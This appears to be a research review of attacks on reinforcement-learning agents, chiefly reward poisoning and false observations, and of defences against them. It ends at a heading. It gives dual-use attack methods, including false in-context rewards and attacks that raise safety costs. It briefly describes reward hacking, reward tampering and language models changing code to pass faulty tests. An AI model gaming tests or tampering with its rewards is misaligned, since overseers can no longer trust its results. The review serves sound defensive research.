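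| Agent | No attack | Random false rewards | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPT, weights frozen | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 34.2 | 94.3 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 38.1 | 88.1 |

The attack multiplied the frozen DPT's regret by five, so freezing the weights did not protect it, although the attack did more damage to the two standard algorithms. In a second test, where the options shared features, DPT's regret rose from about 3 to 71, more than that of a standard algorithm for such tasks, which rose from about 4 to 35. In a small grid with two goals, DPT's total reward fell from 307 to 144. Sasnauskas and colleagues reduced the damage with adversarial training.

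After this attacker stops, the false rewards stay in the context and can continue to mislead the agent until the context is cleared, which requires no retraining. The effect therefore lasts longer than that of a false observation on an agent without memory, but it is easier to undo than ordinary reward poisoning. Such an agent can still learn while its weights are fixed, so whether it is learning should be judged by whether past rewards can influence its future actions.

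Language models can adapt in the same way. In *COBALT* (2026), models wrote programs over several rounds and received test results after each round. When some tests were wrong, even the latest models often changed their code to pass those tests, with no change to their weights.

A model may be unable to tell from the rewards alone that they are false. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) uses a game with two options in which the reported payouts suddenly reverse. Either the payouts have really swapped or the scorekeeper has started to lie, and both explanations predict the same reports forever. Nik Khah then gave models one verified result, which was enough to show which explanation was true. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters identified every lying scorekeeper, but it also accused honest ones 38% of the time when nothing in the game had changed. The model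 dates from 2024 and had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first, so current models may do better.

The effects of false rewards can also outlast a single context. *TextualRL* (Huai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model agents that improve by rewriting the text that guides their behaviour. The system compares several attempts at the same task, proposes a revision, and uses rewards on a separate set of tasks to decide whether to adopt it. An attacker who could falsify those rewards might get a harmful instruction adopted. The agent would then follow it in later tasks until someone removed it, even though the agent's weights never changed.

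## How does the literature classify the two attacks, and where does it mix them up?

Four surveys published between 2018 and 2025 each sort attacks on reinforcement learning by a different criterion. The choice of criterion affects whether state perturbation and reward poisoning end up in clearly separate groups, and each choice obscures something.

### Four ways to sort attacks

In their 2018 survey, Behzadan and Munir sorted attacks by stage. Attacks in the "inference phase" do not change the learned policy, while attacks in the training phase extract, manipulate or disable the learning process. Their summary table divides each stage by the attacker's knowledge of the victim and by whether the attacker alters an observation, a state or a reward. The table therefore correctly separates state perturbation from reward poisoning by both stage and what the attacker alters. However, it has no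 column for actions or for the stored experience a DQN learns from. An attacker who can edit that store can falsify observations and rewards together, so this attack doesn't fit in any one column.

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by whether they target the state, the action, the reward or the model. Reward poisoning gets its own category, but the state category mixes false observations with real changes to the environment. The state category also overlaps with the reward category, because Wu and colleagues list altering the reward function among the ways to manipulate an environment.

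They give the stage only in the columns of their summary table, and their text sometimes fails to distinguish the stages. In their general description of an observation attack, the attacker trains its own policy, builds a replica of the victim and uses the replica to push the victim towards that policy. Behzadan and Munir attacked an agent this way while it was still learning, but Huang and colleagues' attack on trained agents doesn't require the attacker to train a policy.

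In *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving*, Demontis, Pintor and colleagues (2022) wanted to help designers match a defence to a particular threat, so they recorded each attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. They also recorded the type of system under attack: whether it has one agent or several, whether it models its environment, and how it updates its policy.

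This scheme makes a distinction that the other surveys miss, putting attacks with the same aim in different security categories depending on the stage at which they happen. Demontis and colleagues count lowering a trained agent's return as a violation of integrity, because the system still works but makes wrong decisions. They count lowering the return by corrupting the training data as a violation of availability, because the agent never learns to do its job. Their definition of an observation is less helpful because it includes the reward the agent perceives as well as the state. Taken literally, it makes reward poisoning an observation attack, though their tables list the two separately.

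*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas et al., 2024) classifies attacks by whether they change what the agent observes or how the environment behaves. It counts action attacks as changes to the environment, because swapping an agent's actions in effect puts it in an environment where those actions do something else.

They also split true-state attacks by timing. Suppose a driverless car decides to change lanes. If an attacker moves the surrounding cars just before the car pulls out, it acts on out-of-date information. If the attacker moves them after the lane change, the car can observe their new positions before its next decision.

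Schott and colleagues leave reward poisoning out of this scheme because they study the robustness of trained agents, and an agent uses the reward function only during training. That last claim is true of a frozen policy, but not of an agent that keeps learning after release or learns from rewards in its context.

Schott and colleagues cite official terminologies from NIST and the European standards body ETSI, which cover adversarial machine learning in general. NIST's terms identify the stage at which an attack occurs but don't distinguish rewards from observations. A false reward and a false observation both count as data poisoning if they enter a learner's training data, so a reader can't tell from the term alone which signal the attacker altered.

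### Papers under the wrong heading

The clearest disagreements concern two sources from 2017. In *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, Behzadan and Munir attacked agents that had finished training as well as one that was still learning. In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, Kos and Song used false images against agents that played Pong, then retrained agents on such images to make them more resistant. Later authors have classified the two papers as follows:

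| Classified by | Behzadan and Munir (2017) | Kos and Song (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Behzadan and Munir (2018) | Both stages | Training time |
| Zhang and colleagues | Test time | Test time |
| Demontis and colleagues | Training time | Test time |
| Xu and colleagues | Training time | Test time |
| Wu and colleagues | Both stages | Defence |

The label "both stages" is correct for Behzadan and Munir's paper, while the other labels each cover only one stage. Zhang and colleagues cite only the names and the year, so they could mean either of two papers that Behzadan and Munir wrote on such attacks in 2017. Both papers include attacks on agents that were still learning, so Zhang and colleagues' label, "test time", is incomplete in either case.

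Kos and Song's attacks seem better described as test-time attacks. Behzadan and Munir report that the attacks began after the agent had reached its best performance. They also say that Kos and Song retrained an agent, froze it and then evaluated it under "training-time attacks", which is a contradiction because a frozen agent is no longer training.

Some of the labels in Wu and colleagues' summary table are also wrong. They tick the test-time columns for Rakhsha and colleagues' *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* and for *Transferable Environment Poisoning* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), although both papers have "training-time" in their subtitles. They mark a study of noisy observations during training as an attack on the model, but their text discusses it under observations. They also list ReLara as an attack on rewards, although it is a reward-shaping method in which an assistant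 agent generates extra rewards to help the main agent learn faster.

Demontis and colleagues make a different mistake, about which signal the attacker changes. Their tables classify the attacks of Huang and colleagues, Lin and colleagues, and Behzadan and Munir as changes to the environment, but in all three the attacker altered the images the agent received, not the game. They correctly classify Kos and Song's very similar attack as a change to observations. The error matters because their survey is meant to help designers choose defences. A designer who relied on the incorrect entries might guard against physical changes to the environment when the attacker was tampering with the camera feed.

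They also contradict themselves about *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), in which an opponent learns to beat a victim in a two-player game. Their text lists it among test-time attacks, but their table marks it as poisoning. The text is right because the victim's policy was fixed.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues list "Lin et al., 2017" among reward-poisoning attacks on single agents. Demontis and colleagues cite two 2017 papers with a first author named Lin. One describes the strategically timed and enchanting attacks, which falsify observations, and the other is about detecting false observations. If Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues meant either paper, they misclassified it.

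Most of these errors are single citations or table entries, and they don't undermine the papers' own experiments or proofs. They also don't show how common such errors are.

### Where the confusion comes from

The notation makes some of these mistakes easier to make. Behzadan and Munir write s + δ both for a state that an attacker has changed and for a false observation of an unchanged state. Zhang and colleagues write r + δ for a poisoned reward. Each formula adds δ to a signal without showing whether the environment has changed or whether the agent is still learning. In their account of robust reinforcement learning, Wu and colleagues use a single δ for disturbances to either the transitions or the rewards.

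The vocabulary overlaps too. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and colleagues contrast reward poisoning with attacks on observations, yet they call a training record that contains a false reward a "perturbed observation". They say the difference is that a poisoner changes the "actual" reward or state. But in their model the environment still produces the true reward, and they measure the damage by how badly the agent does on true rewards.

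"Policy manipulation" is another ambiguous term. Behzadan and Munir use it for an attack that feeds a learner false images, and Zhang and colleagues use it for a reward poisoner's goal of imposing a target policy. The term describes the effect on the policy without specifying which signal the attacker alters.

Schott and colleagues tried to clarify the vocabulary with three verbs. An attacker "perturbs" whatever it changes directly. It also "disturbs" the environment if it perturbs an action, a state or a transition. It "alters" the part of the task that then looks different to the agent. Someone who swaps an agent's action perturbs the action, disturbs the environment and alters the transitions. Someone who falsifies an observation does not disturb the environment. These terms separate false observations from real changes to the environment, but they don't cover rewards or indicate the stage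 at which the attack occurs.

When an agent keeps learning while in use, it is harder to tell whether an attack belongs to training or to use. Behzadan and Munir describe work by Han and colleagues on an agent that protects a computer network by isolating infected machines. In one attack, the signs of selected rewards are reversed, up to 5% of those in each training step. The agent learned more slowly but, given enough time, still learned the best actions. Behzadan and Munir's summary table lists this work under reward attacks during both training and use, but their text describes a reward attack only during training. The agent in that attack kept learning while in use, which may explain the mistake.

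Adversarial training adds to the confusion because the defender simulates an attacker during training to prepare the agent for real attacks later. Xu and colleagues cite two papers by Zhang, Chen and colleagues as the defence against observation attacks "during training time", but those papers aim to produce a policy that can withstand false observations after training. Protecting a learner from a real attacker who falsifies its observations during training is a different problem, because the defender controls a simulated attacker and can limit what it does.

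Attackers often train their own networks, which can make a test-time attack look like a training-time one. Xu and colleagues class *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019) as a training-time attack, while Demontis and colleagues class it as a test-time attack in which the attacker trains a substitute for the victim. If Demontis and colleagues are right, the training is the attacker's preparation, and the victim has already finished learning.

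Wu and colleagues list the parts of a system that an attacker can target, and they give *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* as their example for the reward function. The attacker in that paper changes only observations. The error may have arisen because a learning attacker also needs a reward, and this one learns from the victim's.

Even "poisoning" has more than one meaning. NIST also uses it for attacks that change a model's parameters directly, which it calls model poisoning. A "poisoned" policy may therefore have learned from false rewards, or someone may have edited its weights after it learned from correct rewards. Protecting the reward signal would prevent only the first attack.

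### Other names for reward poisoning

Several terms mean nearly the same as reward poisoning. Ma and colleagues call it "policy poisoning", after its result. Huang and Zhu write about manipulated "cost signals", where a cost is a reward with the sign reversed. Rakhsha and colleagues use "policy teaching" in their paper's title, a term that can describe a helpful aim as well as a hostile one. Zhang and colleagues point out that their methods would also suit a teacher who designs rewards to help an agent learn the best policy as quickly as possible.

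Behzadan and Munir take the broader idea of a "corrupted reward channel" from a 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues. A corruption function turns the true reward in each state into the reward the agent observes. The definition doesn't specify the cause of the corruption, so it covers a faulty sensor as well as an attacker.

Other terms are narrower, such as "reward delay attack", in which the attacker delays or drops rewards but does not make up values. The agent then credits a real reward to the wrong action. According to Wu and colleagues, Sarkar and colleagues (2022) used such attacks to make DQN agents play Atari games almost randomly. A targeted version taught the agents the attacker's chosen action in 75% of the target states.

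Preference poisoning happens one step earlier, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training language models. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model learns from the reward model's scores. The attacker falsifies some of the comparisons. Wu and colleagues describe RankPoison, which reverses selected comparisons to favour a property such as longer answers. The scores reach the language model unaltered, but they come from a reward model that has learned the wrong preferences.

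### Problems that only resemble reward poisoning

In reward hacking, an agent learns unwanted behavior by exploiting a flaw in the rewards its designer chose, without any outsider falsifying them. In the five-cell corridor with the goal in cell 3, suppose the designer adds a bonus of 0.5 for entering cell 4, to encourage a robot that starts in cell 5. From cell 4, entering the goal is worth 1, but going back and forth between cells 4 and 5 is worth about 1.37. A robot that learns to go back and forth has received exactly the rewards the designer specified, so checking them for tampering wouldn't reveal the flaw.

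In reward tampering, the agent itself interferes with the process that produces its rewards. For example, if the robot could reach the computer that keeps its score, it might learn to enter a higher number. Its rewards would then be false, as in reward poisoning, but keeping outsiders away from the computer would not prevent this.

Online-learning theorists also study rewards chosen by an adversary, who may change them from one episode to the next. The learner both learns from and earns these rewards, and theorists compare its total with what the best fixed policy would have earned from the same rewards. In reward poisoning, the learner learns from rewards that differ from the ones it earns, as the poisoned robot in the corridor did.

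Theorists call a task whose rewards change in this way an "adversarial MDP". The term is easy to confuse with Xu and colleagues' "adversarial MDP attack", in which the false reward function never changes.

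## How can a trained agent be protected against false observations?

A frozen policy can't learn during an attack, so the defender has to either train a more resistant policy beforehand or process each observation before the policy uses it.

A defence may have to correct two weaknesses. The neural network can react sharply to a tiny change in its input, and the policy may rely on accurate observations, as it did in the grid with traps in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a long, wide one. The agent should take the short bridge in clear weather, but the long one may be better in fog. Making the network less sensitive to small input changes would not by itself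 make the agent switch bridges.

Almost every defence also assumes a particular perturbation set B(s), which real attackers need not respect.

### Keeping the policy's output steady

The bound that Zhang, Chen and colleagues proved ties the harm from false observations to the difference they make to the policy's action probabilities. Smoothness regularisation turns this into a training penalty:

L = L_RL + κ · max over ŝ in B(s) of D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

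L_RL is the ordinary training loss, D measures how far apart two sets of action probabilities are, and κ sets the weight of the penalty. D is often the KL divergence, which is easier to compute than the difference used in the bound. That difference is at most √(KL/2). Many robot policies compute an average action and add random noise with a fixed standard deviation σ. For each component of the action, the KL divergence is then the squared shift in the average divided by 2σ². If a false observation shifts the average by 0.2 and σ is 0.5, the divergence is 0.08, and the probability of any set of actions changes by at most 0.2.

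Training has to account for the worst ŝ at every update. One way is to search for it by following a gradient, as an attacker would. Another is convex relaxation, which calculates limits on the network's output that hold for every observation in B(s). The simplest version carries a lowest and a highest possible value through each layer. If x and y can each vary by ±0.1, 2x − y can vary by ±0.3. The true output always stays within the calculated limits, but they are often too wide because the method ignores how the values depend on each other.

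Steadiness can reduce performance when there is no attack. In the five-cell corridor with the goal in cell 3, where the attacker can report cell 4 in place of cell 2, a perfectly steady robot has to use the same action probabilities in cells 2 and 4. If it tosses a coin in every cell, its return from cell 2 is 0.58 with or without the attack. The ordinary robot's return is 1 without the attack and −1 with it.

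### Training against a simulated attacker

Early versions of adversarial training, in which the agent practises against a simulated attacker, used weak gradient attacks. According to Zhang, Chen and colleagues, Behzadan and Munir's version raised an attacked agent's score in Pong from −21 to −5, on a scale from −21 to 21.

The 2021 paper on learned adversaries introduced a stronger method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA):

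1. Freeze the agent and train an attacker to lower its return.
2. Freeze the attacker and train the agent on the observations it falsifies.
3. Repeat both steps.

The paper also tested agents with an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next, because memory had helped in the grid with traps. These agents were more robust. In a later variant, PA-ATLA, the attacker chooses a harmful action, and a gradient is then used to find an observation that pushes the agent toward that action. This simplifies the attacker's task for a robot like Ant, whose observation has 111 numbers and whose action has only 8.

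Alternating training needs about twice as much interaction with the environment, because the attacker has to be trained too. Nakanishi and colleagues avoid this with a method called VALT. The attacker's rewards are the agent's with the sign reversed, and they prove that the same is true of its values. The agent's own Q-values can therefore be used to find the false observation that would harm it most. One version, VALT-EPS, trains the agent on a mixture of the worst observation and random ones. The other, VALT-SOFT, trains a model that picks harmful observations more often than harmless ones.

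The table gives each agent's return without an attack and under the strongest of eight attacks. All the agents learned with SAC, and most of the VALT agents also used a smoothness penalty.

| Robot and budget | No defence | Smoothness penalty | VALT-EPS | VALT-SOFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15 | 10,985 / −51 | 6,350 / 2,026 | 6,027 / 4,647 | 5,881 / 3,584 |
| Hopper, ε = 0.075 | 3,199 / 2,979 | 3,237 / 2,947 | 3,297 / 3,212 | 3,228 / 2,986 |
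| Walker2d, ε = 0.05 | 5,866 / 337 | 5,840 / 5,180 | 5,901 / 3,442 | 5,604 / 4,981 |
| Ant, ε = 0.15 | 6,583 / −1,953 | 6,790 / 68 | 6,332 / 1,487 | 6,719 / 2,757 |

On HalfCheetah, VALT-EPS was more robust, but its clean return was 45% lower. On Hopper there was little to gain, and on Walker2d the simple penalty did best. An older agent that combined PPO with a smoothness penalty kept a return of 3,196 on Ant, more than either version of VALT, but it trained for 10 million steps, compared with 3 million for VALT.

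The size of the attacks used in training also matters. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* reports that HalfCheetah agents trained against perturbations of one fixed size resisted that size but were vulnerable to much smaller or larger ones. Agents trained on random sizes coped with a wider range. The best results came from adjusting the size in each state so that the agent could still recover a set fraction of the gap between the worst-case and the clean return. Without such a limit, a full-strength attack on a narrow bridge could make crossing impossible, and the agent would learn nothing from it. "Reward-preserving" refers to this limit, and the attacks in the experiments alter observations, not rewards.

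The attacker that a defender simulates during training usually does not alter the learning signal. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, for example, the agent chooses its training actions from false observations but updates its Q-values using the true states and rewards. A real attacker with access to the training data could falsify those states and rewards. Success in this kind of training therefore does not show whether an agent would resist poisoned data.

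### Planning for the worst case

Instead of practising against an attacker, an agent can estimate how badly each action might turn out under attack. A 2022 method, WocaR-RL, trains an extra Q-network on the target

y = rₜ + γ min over a in A(sₜ₊₁) of Q(sₜ₊₁, a)

where A(sₜ₊₁) contains every action that a permitted false observation could cause. Ordinary Q-learning takes the maximum over all actions instead. The policy then learns to prefer actions with high worst-case values.

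An agent can also apply this reasoning while it is in use. In belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning, the agent keeps a list, called a belief, of all the states it could be in, given its past observations and actions. For each action, it finds the lowest Q-value across those states, then takes the action whose lowest value is highest.

This would free the robot trapped in the corridor. When the attacker reports cell 4, the robot could be in cell 2, 4 or 5. The lowest value across these cells is 0.62 for both left and right, so suppose it breaks the tie by moving left. If the episode continues, it must now be in cell 1 or cell 4. The attacker reports cell 1, as before, which rules out cell 4 because that is three cells away. The robot must therefore be in cell 1, and it moves right twice to the goal regardless of what the attacker reports. Its return is 0.62 instead of −1. An attacker who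 reported cell 2 at the second step could delay it by one more move, for a return of 0.46. But the robot can also lose return when nobody is attacking. If it starts in cell 2 and receives the correct position, it still can't rule out cells 1 and 4, so it moves left first and earns 0.62 instead of 1.

The paper on pessimistic behaviour tests whether the protection comes from learning pessimistic Q-values or from choosing actions pessimistically. It introduces PB-GT, an agent that collects training data by choosing actions pessimistically but learns ordinary Q-values. The experiments pair each set of Q-values with each way of choosing actions. The main test is a 5-by-5 grid where each step gives a reward of −1, one cell holds gold worth 10 and another a bomb worth −10. The attacker can shift the reported position by one cell, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. The last column averages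 each agent's lowest return across 21 learned attackers and a run without an attack.

| Q-values | Choice of action | No attack | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no attacker in training | Highest value | 7 | −969 |
| Ordinary, PB-GT training | Highest value | 7 | −950 |
| Ordinary, PB-GT training | Best worst case | −732 | −848 |
| Pessimistic | Highest value | −15 | −976 |
| Pessimistic | Best worst case | −687 | −744 |

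Most of the protection comes from the way the agent chooses actions, so a defender can't save computation by training pessimistically and then dropping the worst-case search. On this grid, however, the defense did almost as much harm as the attack. The agent's belief still contained three or four cells on average when nobody was attacking, and avoiding the bomb kept it wandering until the time limit in about 70% of episodes.

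The same rule worked much better in a continuous version of the grid, where the attacker could shift each coordinate by 0.25, half the length of a move. There the pessimistic agent earned 3.7 without an attack and 1.3 against an attacker trained to defeat it, while an ordinary agent earned 4.1 and −18.1. The pessimistic agent needed its memory of earlier observations, because an agent that considered every position near the latest observation but ignored earlier observations earned −0.6 without an attack and −28.2 with one. The pessimistic agent's belief also relied on an exact model of how the agent moves, which a robot outside a simulator may lack.

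Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, estimate the return under attack without a simulated attacker or an extra network. Their method, Advis, reuses the runs that an agent records during ordinary training:

1. Convex relaxation gives the range over which a permitted false observation could shift the agent's average action in each recorded state.
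2. Within that range, Advis finds the lowest probability of taking the recorded action if the action turned out better than expected, and the highest if it did not.
3. It divides this probability by the one the agent actually used, and multiplies the ratios along the run to get a weight.
4. The weighted average of the recorded returns estimates the return under attack, and training tries to raise it or bring it closer to the clean return.

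A run with ratios of 0.5 and 0.8 has a weight of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. On long runs the weights become useless, since 200 ratios of 0.95 multiply to about 0.00004. Andam and colleagues therefore use short stretches of each run, limit extreme weights and increase ε gradually.

The comparison covers six defences, each trained with PPO for 2 million steps. The figures are each defence's return without an attack and under the strongest attack. Radial, a 2021 method, includes a similar worst-case policy in its training loss, but only one step at a time.

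| Defence | HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15 | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Walker2d, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| Radial | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

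Advis has the highest return under attack on all three robots, but the lowest clean return on Hopper and the second lowest on Walker2d. Its lead over Radial on HalfCheetah is far smaller than the variation in either score. Andam and colleagues chose the final settings using the same attacks that produced these scores, which probably makes all six defences look more robust than they are.

### Cleaning and checking observations

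A defender can also try to remove the perturbation before the policy sees it. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (Luu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) does this by rounding. The method learns a short list of typical values for each number in the observation and replaces each reading with the nearest value on the list. If the list is 0, 1 and 2 and the true reading is 1.1, an attacker who can shift it by up to 0.3 changes nothing, because everything from 0.8 to 1.4 rounds to 1. A true reading of 1.4 is less safe, because the attacker can push it past 1.5 and make it round to 2.

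A shorter list blocks more attacks but discards more information, which slightly reduced accuracy on clean data in a test on recorded robot movements. Rounding also hinders attackers who follow a gradient, since a tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded value unchanged. It hinders a learned attacker like the one in the 2021 paper less, because that attacker needs no gradients. The method learns its lists from true observations during training, so it too assumes that the training data are clean.

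Other defences use a neural network to reconstruct the clean observation. These denoisers take more computation, and Luu and colleagues point out that an attacker can use gradients to mislead them too. Sun and colleagues' SHIFT attack, which shows the agent believable false scenes, got past two of these denoisers.

Detection methods look for signs of an attack without changing the observation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues cite an earlier scheme in which a master agent watches for an attacker and switches between several policies. A belief could also be used to detect attacks. If no state fits both the agent's history and its latest observation, either the attacker has exceeded the assumed budget or the agent's model of its environment is wrong. In that case, the agent in the paper on pessimistic behaviour returns to its ordinary rule, though this never happened in the runs the paper logged.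 This check would not detect an attacker who stays within the budget.

### What a certificate guarantees

Tests can show only that particular attacks fail, whereas a certificate is a proof that covers every attack within a stated budget. It may apply to a single action or to the whole return.

Convex relaxation can certify that an attack will not change an agent's action. If the Q-value of moving left is between 4.1 and 4.6 for every permitted observation, and the Q-value of moving right is between 3.2 and 3.9, no permitted attack can change the choice. This does not show that the choice is good, or how the rest of the run will go. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, describe several earlier methods, including CARRL (2020), which picks the action with the highest guaranteed Q-value, and CROP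 (2022), which can certify either that an action will not change or that the return will not fall below some level.

Certificates for the return usually rely on randomised smoothing, in which the agent adds random noise to every observation before acting on it. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, an attacker who shifts an observation by a distance ε only moves the centre of a bell curve. The probability of any outcome that depends on that observation can then change by at most

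2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If σ is 0.2 and ε is 0.1, the limit is about 0.20. In a game with scores between 0 and 500, shifting one observation could then lower the average score by no more than about 99 points. The guarantee covers the agent with the noise added, so the agent has to keep adding it in use.

Li and colleagues extend such guarantees to people who care about bad outcomes as well as the average. They measure a policy by

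U = (1/β) log E[exp(βG)]

where G is the return, E is the average over runs and β is a negative number. For small β, this is roughly the average return minus a penalty for its variance. A policy that earns 0 or 10 with equal probability has an average of 5, but with β at −0.2 its U is only 2.8. Li and colleagues calculate a lower limit on U from a sample of unattacked runs and allow for sampling error, so the limit holds with 99% confidence.

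Their budget applies to the whole run, whereas the robot experiments above allow a perturbation of size ε at every step. Under their usual measure, shifts of length 0.1 at each of 100 steps have a combined length of 1. Their calculation also assumes that the attacker alters only the first observation. They argue that this captures long-term effects because the first mistake influences everything that follows, but it leaves out what an attacker could do by responding to later events.

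In a spacecraft-landing game, a pole-balancing game and a machine-maintenance problem, policies trained to avoid risk generally had better guarantees than those trained only for average performance, especially for large budgets. The maintenance problem shows a possible reason: a cautious policy repairs the machine earlier, so a small error in the observed wear is less likely to change its decision. Too much caution lowered the guarantee again, because the policy made needless repairs.

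### Tests that make a defence look strong

A learned attacker has training settings, such as a learning rate. If a tester chooses them badly, the attacker learns little and the agent looks robust. Andam and colleagues trained one type of attacker with 432 combinations of settings against each of six defences. Few of the strongest 5% of combinations against one defence were also among the strongest 5% against another, so a tester can't tune an attacker once and reuse the settings for other defences. Their main comparison used 2,328 attackers per agent, while earlier papers typically used 30 to 200, and took about 8,300 hours of processor time for each robot.

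An agent's average return across attackers can hide serious failures. In the same study, the agent with the best average failed badly against some attackers, while another agent did not. The ranking can also depend on how many of the strongest attackers the average includes. On Walker2d, Advis did better than the smoothness penalty against the strongest 2% of attackers, but worse when the average covered more of them.

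Published scores for the same defence can therefore differ widely. On HalfCheetah with an ε of 0.15, WocaR-RL scored 1,566 in Nakanishi and colleagues' tests and −89 in Andam and colleagues', while ATLA scored 3,504 and 343 respectively. The weaker attackers in Nakanishi and colleagues' tests may explain part of the gap, but they also trained their ATLA agents for five times as long and added a smoothness penalty.

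To test a defence properly, an attacker also has to know what the defence relies on. In the paper on pessimistic behaviour, the fully pessimistic agent averaged −159 against attackers that could see the true position but not the agent's belief, and −435 against attackers that could see both. In the continuous grid, a standard gradient attack left even the undefended agent with a return of 4.1, but a learned attacker drove it to −18.1, which a tester using only the gradient attack would have missed.

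### When the return hides the damage

Safe reinforcement learning trains an agent to earn as much reward as it can while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit. The cost might count the steps on which a robot speeds or leaves its corridor. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, designed false observations to raise this cost. In a driving simulator, their attack raised the average cost per episode from 0.01 to 11.93 but lowered the return only from 256.5 to 246.7, so a test that measured only the return would have shown almost nothing wrong.

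They also attacked a small real robot on an indoor track by altering the numbers that its vision software passes to the policy. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs. Random changes within the same limit did not make it leave the track in any of five runs.

In simulation, Fan and colleagues tested six ready-made defences against their attack. The table gives the average safety cost per episode for four of them at ε = 0.10. The CarCircle task uses a car, and the other two tasks use drones.

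| Training | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Attacker that raises reward | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Attacker that raises safety cost | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Best smoothness penalty | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |

Adversarial training had worked well against random noise on CarCircle, but it gave little protection against this attack and made matters worse on DroneRun. The best smoothness penalty nearly eliminated the cost on two tasks but reduced the clean return on DroneRun from 1,137 to 553. Each figure comes from a single trained controller, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

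A wider safety margin also helped. On CarRun, where a car has to stay within a corridor and a speed limit, controllers trained with a different algorithm drove more slowly and had returns of 721 to 794 without an attack, compared with 853 for the usual controller. They incurred no safety cost under attacks with an ε of up to 0.10. When Fan and colleagues doubled ε to 0.20, the cost rose to between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the usual controller.

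## How can a learner be protected against false rewards?

A learner can't recognise a false reward by looking at it. If an attacker could change every reward by any amount, the learner couldn't tell from the data which policy was best. Some tasks resist small changes to the rewards without any defence, as Zhang and colleagues and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues showed. For other tasks, a defender has to assume some limit on what the attacker will do or can reach, and defences differ mainly in which limit they assume.

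### Working back from the poisoned rewards

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the attacker makes the smallest changes to the rewards that let the target policy outperform every alternative by a margin ε. The defender receives the full table of poisoned rewards and knows how actions lead from one state to the next, but doesn't know the true rewards.

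An attacker that changes the rewards as little as possible leaves a trace. It lowers a rival action's value only as far as it must, so any rival it lowered ends up exactly ε behind the action it is promoting. If a rival is more than ε behind, the attacker had no need to lower it.

Suppose a task has one state and three actions, A, B and C. The poisoned rewards are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and ε is 0.1. B's reward is exactly ε below A's, so the attacker may have raised A's and lowered B's. The smallest change, measured by the sum of squares, moves both rewards by the same amount. The true rewards are therefore 0.5 − α for A and 0.4 + α for B, where α is unknown but not negative. C's reward is genuine.

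An agent that always takes A could earn far less than 0.5. An agent that takes A and B equally often earns 0.45 on average, because α cancels out. No other policy has a better worst case. If the true rewards were 0 for A and 0.9 for B, the undefended agent, which always takes A, would earn nothing, and the defended one would earn 0.45.

With many states, the defender also has to account for how often each policy visits each state. Banihashem and colleagues show that the policy with the best worst-case return can then be found with a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. (McMahan and colleagues write that this defence can't be computed efficiently, which seems to be a mistake.) The defended policy's true return is always at least as high as its return under the poisoned rewards, so the defender can calculate a guaranteed minimum from the poisoned rewards. In a chain of four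 states, the best policy scored 0.34, the attacker's target policy −0.42 and the defended policy 0.03, where the score is the return multiplied by 1 − γ.

The defender has to guess ε, and the defence can fail if the guess is too low. If the defender in the three-action task assumes that ε is at most 0.05, the gap of 0.1 looks genuine, and the agent always takes A, as it would with no defence. An attacker who knows the defender's limit can defeat it by choosing a larger margin, though this requires larger changes to the rewards. Guessing too high can also reduce the agent's reward. If nobody has poisoned the rewards and A's true reward is 0.5, an agent that alternates between A and B receives 0.05 less on average than one that always takes A.

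Random noise in the rewards is also a problem, because it blurs the exact margins that the method has to detect. Even with the guaranteed minimum, the defended policy doesn't always beat the undefended one. In some environments, it does worse than the attacker's target policy under some possible true rewards.

### Learning how the attacker behaves

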